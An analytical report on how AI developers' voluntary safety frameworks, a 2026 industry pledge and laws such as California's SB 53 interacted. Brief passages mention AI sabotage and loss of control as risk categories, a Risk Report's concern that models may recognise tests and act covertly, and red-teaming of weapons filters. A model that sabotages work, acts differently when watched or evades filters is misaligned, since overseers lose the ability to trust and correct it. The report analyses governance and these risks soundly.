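Some critics think the pledge is taking the place of a law the country needs. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing for enormous stock market listings would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. The history of derivatives supports this worry. A congressman treated the dealers' 1995 framework as having achieved much of what his own bill was meant to do, and a law passed five years later limited regulators' powers.

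Supporters see the pledge as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The signed text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, also wanted to start by finding out which rules companies thought they could operate under, and suggested some form of certification. On this view, companies and auditors would learn what works before Congress required it.

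Others welcome the pledge because it is voluntary. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londoño wrote this for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation. Supporters of the pledge may therefore disagree about whether a law should follow.

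Voluntary steps can also serve as an argument for legislation. When Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, spoke for Warner's bill, he cited recent safety incidents and the measures some companies had taken in response. Similarly, in the Walmart experiment, a company's efforts led people to expect less resistance to a law.

The pledge became more specific between September and December, when the companies accepted deadlines. In the meantime, Democrats had won the midterm elections, and members of Congress were preparing for new debates on AI safety in 2027. A company that thought a law had become more likely would have had a reason to show quick progress. But a task force would normally set deadlines a few months after an agreement, so the timing is weak evidence that the companies were responding to the election.

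In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed a British pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. The signatories promised in ten principles, among other things, to build AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design and to keep it under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are so general that a politician would struggle to argue that they made a law unnecessary.

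### The laws that passed anyway

The best evidence that voluntary codes don't prevent legislation is that California, New York and Illinois all adopted frontier safety laws after the leading developers had published frameworks. Similarly, the chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary code, in 1989 and faced much tougher federal air pollution law a year later. The AI frameworks may still have softened the state laws. California's SB 53 is milder than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but developers' lobbying against that bill could explain the difference just as well.

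The September pledge may be early preparation for an existing state law at least as much as an attempt to prevent new ones. In July, Illinois had already decided to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, so a signatory covered by that law was promising to hire outside evaluators a little over a year before it would have to. States have continued to legislate on AI, although Duball notes that much of their recent work covers narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. It is too early to tell whether the pledge has discouraged further frontier laws, because most state legislatures had finished their yearly sessions before the companies signed it.

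By 4 December there were three proposals in Congress for a federal AI regulator, so the pledge had not ended interest in a law. But proposing a law is easy, and none of the many derivatives bills of the mid-1990s passed. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also wrote to the chair of the White House AI task force asking for common security standards for autonomous agents, which suggests that they, at least, did not think the pledge was enough.

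The companies could also prevent stricter rules by getting the pledge written into law. If Congress made the four promises compulsory and, as Cruz would like, overrode the patchwork of state laws, supporters could say that the pledge had led to a law, but developers might escape Illinois's audits or New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll, however, would bar states from regulating AI, and half would let the states act until Congress passes its own rules.

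## Did AI frameworks tighten and loosen with the prospect of law?

Most revisions to companies' frameworks made some promises stricter and others looser, and the largest loosening came in February 2026, eight weeks after California's framework law took effect. Companies therefore did not simply tighten their frameworks when a law looked likely and loosen them when it didn't. The early designers also wanted their policies to lead to regulation, which suggests they were not only reacting to it.

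### What the designers wanted

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the idea of a responsible scaling policy, the kind of framework that Anthropic was first to adopt. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In February 2026 he said he had originally hoped such policies would push companies to build safeguards in time, because missing a public target is embarrassing, and would help people agree on which risks matter. He had also hoped they would be a testbed for regulation, since a government can more easily require a safeguard that several developers already use.

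Karnofsky hoped that lawmakers would treat company practice as a "floor" and build on it if the political will for regulation was strong. If it was weak, he thought voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get. He described this thinking more than two years later, as an Anthropic employee, but METR's text from 2023 supports his account. It presented the policies as a first step towards stricter rules based on tests for dangerous abilities.

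From the start, METR also treated failure to get a law as one reason a developer might relax a promise. It suggested that a developer could continue without the promised safeguards if other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

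Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, describes the company's safety policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Anthropic wanted laws requiring developers to publish such policies and the results of their risk evaluations, with some way to check that both were accurate. It warned that companies could otherwise "simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It therefore also wanted the law to encourage good policies, for example by naming the threats they must address, but was unsure how best to do this. It urged governments to act within 18 months, a period that ended in April 2026.

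Before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, the campaign group ControlAI argued that companies were promoting responsible scaling so they could keep building more powerful models without binding limits. Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, objected that the policies fell short of ordinary risk management and could falsely reassure policymakers.

Lobbying records help somewhat in choosing between these views. A company that wants to forestall a law should oppose bills as strict as its own policy, and OpenAI and Meta did oppose SB 1047. Anthropic first asked legislators to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The prototype view therefore fits Anthropic better than its competitors, although Anthropic also helped to soften the bill. Anthropic already had the kind of policy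 it wanted the law to require, so compliance would have cost it less than it would have cost a company without one.

### From precise promises to flexible ones, 2023 to 2024

The threat of regulation grew after the first frameworks appeared, until the summer of 2024. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests in October 2023, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 the following August.

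Some early promises were specific. Anthropic promised to test its models at least every three months, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It would use 1% of that compute to draw out a model's abilities, and leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase. OpenAI's trial framework of December 2023 allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind was more tentative in May 2024, and aimed to implement its framework fully by early 2025.

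Anthropic issued version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, sixteen days after the veto. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the changes. Anthropic replaced the 1% rule and the sixfold margin with general requirements, and specified what its future safeguards should achieve instead of which measures to use. If a model could survive and copy itself, the policy now required more tests rather than automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped a promise to protect its existing models from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers.

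Other changes tightened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also had to make a positive case that a model was well below each threshold, instead of relying on tests it had chosen in advance. SaferAI nevertheless lowered its score for Anthropic from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, mainly because qualitative descriptions had replaced defined thresholds and measures.

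Sixteen days is too short for the veto to have prompted a rewrite of this size, though Anthropic may have expected the veto or waited for it. Anthropic's own experience is a more direct explanation. When it reviewed its first year under the framework, it found that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it didn't think current methods could predict one with confidence. These problems would have made Anthropic want to change the rule whatever legislators were doing.

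Anthropic also made it easier to loosen its own restrictions in response to competitors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic could do this in 2023 only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to press the US government for regulation.

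### Diverging prospects in 2025

The prospect of AI regulation receded in the United States in 2025 but grew in the European Union. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, while EU officials were drafting the Code of Practice for duties that would begin in August.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also released frameworks, xAI's as a draft, around the time of the Paris AI summit in February, the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. This voluntary deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish even as the prospect of American regulation was receding, but it did not ensure strong commitments. Google revised its framework the same month and recommended a security level for each threshold, but said that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers did.

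OpenAI's second version followed on 15 April. Besides removing persuasion, OpenAI narrowed the scope by moving nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, for which it promised no particular safeguards. But it now explained how it decided which risks to track, and required a written report on whether its safeguards were good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed a loosening that the company's own list of changes omitted. OpenAI had previously promised to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to bring out dangerous abilities, but now promised this only for models whose weights it planned to release.

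OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without such safeguards. Within seven months, the three leading American developers had all made some of their promises depend more openly on what others did, with OpenAI attaching the strictest conditions.

This shared change is some of the best evidence that the fading prospect of American regulation mattered. A binding law would also apply to competitors, so a company that expects one has less need for such a clause. A month before the revision, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation, which suggests it thought state rules were avoidable. But competition had also increased. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time and whose weights anyone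 could download. The companies may also have copied one another.

Anthropic made smaller changes that spring. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. In May it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders.

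Google, by contrast, tightened its framework in September. It added manipulation to the risks it covers and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. The EU's duties had just begun to apply, and Newsom signed SB 53 a week later. The timing fits the idea that approaching laws make frameworks stricter, but Anthropic's next revision fits it less well.

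### Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment

Anthropic had described its old policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if a model could help a well-resourced team create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the model won't significantly raise the chance of a catastrophe. This would probably require security at RAND's level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Anthropic itself promises only to apply safeguards at least as strong as its current ones (ASL-3)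 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the threat.

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards. Previously, it started from a high level and could go lower if competitors failed to match it. Now it starts lower and promises to do more only in certain circumstances. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
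- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two conditions would be hard to establish, because companies know little about their competitors' unreleased models and security. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement.

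In return, Anthropic offered more disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. The reports cover released models, as well as any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the industry is high but goes ahead partly because other developers would impose the risk anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report.

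Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August (2026) shows how detailed such reports can be. The company divides its argument about dangerous behaviour by its own models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The other new document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only moderate confidence in February that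 it would meet this goal by January 2027, but met it in October 2026. Goals like this can produce useful work, but the company chooses them and judges whether it has met them.

Anthropic added sabotage by AI systems to the policy's scope and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy became less precise about future safeguards, replacing lists of controls with a requirement for a "strong argument", but more precise about what Anthropic would publish and when. The procedure for amending the policy remained similar. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Roadmap is easier to change, although Anthropic says it will try not to lower goals just because it can't meet them.

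Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, but became more favourable after studying the policy. They think a company should be honest about what it will do, and had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value the information about internal models, which no other developer provided in such a structured way. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while reporting high risk may not. They also fear that other companies will drop their own promises to pause without disclosing more.

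### Later versions and the threshold of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. None restored the pause commitment, though in April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. Later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) both tightened and loosened its disclosure rules. Anthropic must now state publicly, at a high level, when it has removed material from a report. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is plausible, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

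Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice. By July, the threshold would be met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reached twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, twice the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The company added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

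That revision made the threshold harder to reach in one situation, but Anthropic still declared in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. METR had already suggested that Anthropic might be late to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

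The February rewrite therefore had practical consequences within nine months. Williams and Freund point out that the new threshold was based on the old policy's definition of a higher threshold. Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed that higher threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. The definition was later changed, so the two thresholds are not identical, and Anthropic could have tried to use its exception for competitors. Still, Anthropic had already removed the obligation to stop when it reached something close to its old stopping point.

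Anthropic then slowed down anyway, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at improving future ones.

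In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these steps as a start on following a law he would like Congress to pass. The law would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. The steps resemble signalling by over-compliance, because losing six weeks is a considerable disadvantage when, according to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that delayed every company would remove that disadvantage. But someone who sincerely believed the technology was becoming dangerous would do the same.

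None of this appears in the framework. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, so someone comparing only the texts would conclude that the company had become less cautious during 2026.

### Did the policy loosen because regulation looked unlikely?

Karnofsky denies that Anthropic rewrote its safety framework because it had just realised that adequate regulation was unlikely, which he considers old news. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and says its main purpose was to correct flaws in the original design.

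He argues that the old policy pushed many teams to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which he believes Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved. He thinks this worked because the target was ambitious but achievable. The next level of safeguards, however, seemed to require protecting model weights from state hackers within about two years. He saw no way to do that without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

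According to Karnofsky, the prospect of such a pause put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models were below the thresholds. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted risk assessments without that pressure. He also came to doubt that a company could tell clearly when its models had become dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, it had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high, and it could not show that the risk was low.

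Yet his case for dropping the pause commitment also depends on the absence of regulation. He argues that some competitors would see an opportunity if Anthropic stopped alone, and that this might be different with broad political support for regulating AI as strictly as nuclear power. He does not think voluntary policies alone can keep the risk low. Anthropic gives the same reason for dropping the commitment in version 3.0, warning that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful ones stopped.

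The lack of regulation may therefore have been a cause of the rewrite even if no recent political event triggered it. If Anthropic had expected a law that required level 4 security of every leading developer, its commitment would have put it at less of a disadvantage to its competitors. But such a law would not have removed the pressure on staff to say that a model was below a threshold that required expensive safeguards, and might have increased it if crossing the threshold had legal consequences.

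The timing makes sense if disclosure rules are distinguished from rules that require particular safeguards. By February 2026, California's law was in force, New York had passed a similar one, and the EU's obligations applied. These laws require companies to assess and disclose risks, but none requires level 4 security or sets a point at which every developer must pause. Anthropic added disclosure, which laws increasingly required, and withdrew promises about future safeguards, which no law was likely to require soon. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with what California and the EU expect companies to report to officials. However, Anthropic keeps separate documents for legal compliance, so it did not need to rewrite its voluntary policy to comply.

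The rewrite also reflects a more modest view of how company practice influences the law. Karnofsky found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safeguard would slow the industry down. He now hopes that companies will adopt more measures that don't, and that laws will gradually require them. This may be realistic, but it could also lead companies to offer legislators the practices that burden them least. Anthropic reasons that one company can't solve the problem alone. Williams and Freund instead conclude from this that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and in early 2026 its efforts seemed to fall short of that. Amodei's proposal in November partly answers this criticism.

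### Attempts to score the companies

Three groups have tried to measure companies' promises or performance more systematically. Their results can help check conclusions drawn from individual documents, although none of the groups set out to test the effect of expected laws.

Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by 2024. They divided the eight commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

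A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of security, not that the company had none. Companies have good reasons to keep some measures secret, although they can say which standard they follow. The study also gives each company only one score, so it can't show whether performance declined after Trump took office. It does show that companies left much of what they had promised unproven when no law required them to report on it.

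In 2025, SaferAI researchers assessed twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost all lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear threshold for pausing development.

The 52% figure is useful because at least one developer had already published each of the practices it counts, so the others could not easily call them impossible to write down. But the researchers had to decide how much each criterion should count, and a framework can score well without affecting what the company does. The 2025 scores also can't be compared directly with SaferAI's 2024 ratings, which used a different scale and criteria.

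The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, covers a wider range of conduct. Outside experts grade companies on subjects that include safety frameworks, current harms and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. The Summer 2026 edition links fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines, which is the most direct connection to regulation that any of the three projects makes.

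That connection is plausible, since a company that must soon publish a framework has a reason to prepare one. But the evidence for it is the graders' interpretation of events, with no comparison group of similar companies that faced no deadline. The index also relies on what companies disclose, and laws such as SB 53 make them disclose more, so a company's grade could rise even if its practices stayed the same. A more detailed document can also contain weaker promises, as Anthropic's version 3.0 does.

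### Competition and capability changed too

Each major revision to a framework coincided with a change in the prospect of law, but also with a change in the technology, the competition or the company's own experience.

| Revision | Prospect of law | Main changes to the text | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | SB 1047 vetoed two weeks earlier | Wider scope, less precise tests, broader exception for competitors | Anthropic had struggled to follow its first testing rules |
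| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower in Washington, higher in Brussels | Narrower scope, new exception for competitors | DeepSeek was catching up; OpenAI expected its models to reach "High" biological risk soon |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The House was about to vote to block state AI laws | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Anthropic was about to apply that standard for the first time |
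| Google, September 2025 | EU duties in force, SB 53 awaiting signature | Manipulation added, more reviews of internal use | Models were becoming more persuasive and better at AI research |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | SB 53 in force, but no law setting specific safeguards in sight | Pause commitment dropped, Risk Reports added | Models were approaching the threshold for AI research |

The entries in the last column explain the loosening at least as well as the prospect of law does. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's first threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder, so the pause commitment was becoming a greater burden. Companies could have loosened their promises in 2025 and 2026 even if the prospect of regulation had stayed the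 same.

The explanations are also connected. More capable models make a promise harder to keep, but they also alarm the public and make regulation more likely. Strong competitors make a company reluctant to act alone and give politicians a reason not to burden domestic developers. With only a handful of companies and revisions, researchers could not separate these effects even if they knew exactly how likely a law seemed each month.

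Outsiders can't measure capability well enough to adjust for it, either. METR had unusually broad access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

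## What changed when the law made companies follow their own frameworks?

Since 1 January 2026, a law called SB 53 has let California fine large frontier developers that break their own safety frameworks. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a compliance framework, which they treat as separate from their voluntary one. The compliance frameworks cover more risks, but OpenAI's commits the company to much less specific action than its voluntary framework does.

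### What SB 53 requires

The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

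The law sets no minimum standard for any of these approaches. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. A developer must have thresholds for such risks, but it decides where to put them, which tests to run and how strong the safeguards should be. A California State Assembly analysis called this a "very light-touch approach".

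California therefore made the companies' own frameworks binding regardless of their quality. SaferAI's researchers had assessed twelve frameworks in 2025, however, and none scored above 35%.

A developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. The total could be higher if one failure counted as several violations, but the law has no rule for counting them.

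Most evidence of a violation would be inside the company. SB 53 makes some of it public by requiring a large developer to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally and monthly updates on any investigation.

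A company can still change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company that was about to break a promise could therefore weaken it first. It is unclear whether the company could rely on the new wording before publishing it.

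### Promising less and keeping more

Companies already had reasons to avoid precise promises, and a law like California's adds another by letting the government penalize them for not following their own frameworks. A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. It might include only the safeguards it already has and leave out those it hopes to develop. That would make the framework more accurate, but the company would lose a public target that could have pushed it to improve.

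The fine alone is probably too small to influence companies this large very much. An investigation could cost them more, and so could lawsuits by customers or investors who cite an official finding. A company about to sell shares to the public might be especially keen to avoid such a finding.

Anthropic made the main argument on the other side in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), saying that SB 53 ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" when models become more capable or competition intensifies. A company can still drop a promise, but it has to publish the change and justify it, which gives employees, journalists and legislators a chance to object. In April 2025, a former employee noticed that OpenAI had loosened a testing promise without including it in its list of changes. If SB 53 had applied and the change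 was material, OpenAI would have had to justify it.

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives a company a reason to promise less when it first writes one, but it also makes existing promises harder to drop. Which effect is larger depends on how much the company had promised before the law and whether it leaves those promises in the document the law covers.

Anthropic's pause commitment shows why it matters which document contains a commitment. Just over two months after making its argument about quiet abandonment, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, partly because of competition. It published a long explanation and a list of changes. But Anthropic had already designated the policy as voluntary, so its own rules required this disclosure, not SB 53.

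### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy to describe what it considers best practice, including where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

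The table compares the March 2026 version of the compliance framework with version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The details of the compliance framework come from the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
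| Harm in view | For example, more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage | The most extreme harm, such as threats to human existence |
| Thresholds | Two tiers for each risk, exploratory for manipulation | Two for weapons and one for each other risk, partly numerical for AI research |
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether to add safeguards | Anthropic keeps certain minimum safeguards and explains in a Risk Report why it is going ahead; it promises to delay only in some competitive situations |
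| Amendment | SB 53 requires publication and a justification within 30 days | The board approves changes, and Anthropic publishes them by the day they take effect |

Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework differ most in their coverage of cyberattacks. The voluntary policy has no threshold for them, even though Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The compliance framework has two thresholds, one for a model that gives attackers meaningful help and one for a model that can carry out complete operations by itself. Anthropic does study cyber risks outside the voluntary policy, but anyone who read only that policy would miss a danger that was already affecting the company's releases.

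Harmful manipulation probably entered Anthropic's compliance framework because of European law. Anthropic did not mention it when announcing the framework in December, and SB 53 doesn't cover it. The EU's Code of Practice covers it, and by March the framework had two tiers for it. By July, Anthropic (2026) listed manipulation among the risks the framework assesses. The December version may already have covered manipulation even though the announcement left it out.

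Anthropic keeps two documents because it wants the voluntary policy to concentrate on the risks it considers most important, instead of expanding to meet every legal obligation. The documents' different definitions of harm make this reason plausible. An incident that kills 60 people is catastrophic under SB 53 but far below the level of harm that the voluntary policy addresses. If Anthropic merged the documents, it would have to explain at each point which definition it meant.

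The voluntary policy is the more specific of the two about what Anthropic will do. The company plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Although SB 53 does not require this, the company also promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

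In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to publish a new version of the policy no later than the day it takes effect, while the law allows 30 days. But neither that policy nor the framework required by law contains a general promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic has kept its more detailed plans in the voluntary policy, and both documents leave the company wide discretion.

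### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI names it as its framework under SB 53 and intends it to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It differs from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework more than Anthropic's two documents differ from each other.

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework (2025) |
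|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Harm in view | For example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Thresholds | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation, which has none | "High" and "Critical" for each risk |
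| If safeguards fall short | OpenAI does not release the model until further measures sufficiently reduce the risk | OpenAI must meet set security and safeguard standards at "High", and halt development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival releases a similar model without safeguards | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on certain conditions |
| Amendment | The legal department oversees changes, board members review material ones, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days | OpenAI accepts no legal duty to give reasons |

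OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is unusually good evidence that a law changed what a company wrote. Thirteen months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its compliance framework listed harmful manipulation as one of four risks. The EU's Code, which OpenAI had signed, requires signatories to address this risk. OpenAI had not added it back to the voluntary Preparedness Framework, so the company probably had not changed its mind about the danger.

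But OpenAI promised very little about manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is a reasonable argument, because an influence campaign depends on how people use a model across many accounts, which a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. Without tiers, though, outsiders have no threshold they could accuse OpenAI of crossing.

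OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological risks in the name of a category, but the category's two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and promises more research.

Similarly, OpenAI adopted the legal definition of harm without changing which abilities count as dangerous. Its compliance framework counts an incident with 51 deaths as severe, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands. But the compliance framework's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons uses nearly the same words as the voluntary "High" threshold, and its top tier matches "Critical".

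OpenAI did change what happens when a model has those abilities. In the Preparedness Framework, each threshold triggers particular requirements. In the compliance framework, the tiers help OpenAI estimate risk, but none of them requires a named safeguard or a halt to development. OpenAI instead makes one general promise not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it decides what is acceptable. SB 53 requires a framework to cover outside evaluators, but OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

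The general promise is stricter than the voluntary framework in that it has no exception for competitors' behaviour, so OpenAI would find it harder to defend weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's dangerous model.

The public document may also be vaguer than what European officials see. For the EU, OpenAI describes it as a public summary of a separate safety and security framework. That framework could contain specific commitments that would help attackers or competitors if published. Californian readers can compare the company's conduct only with the public text.

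The EU's Code is a large part of why the companies chose similar risks. METR (2025) had published sample wording for a framework, based mainly on the Code, and its headings, such as "Risk identification" and "Risk acceptance determination", closely match those in OpenAI's document. The law has therefore made coverage more uniform. It has had less effect on the strength of the safeguards, because neither SB 53 nor a standard set of headings determines how much protection a company must promise.

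Separating the documents may not protect the companies as much as they hope. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The voluntary documents arguably fit this definition too. OpenAI also states that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. The attorney general could argue that a company can't exempt a promise from the law by putting it in a separate document. The companies could reply that the law requires one framework and that they have clearly identified it.

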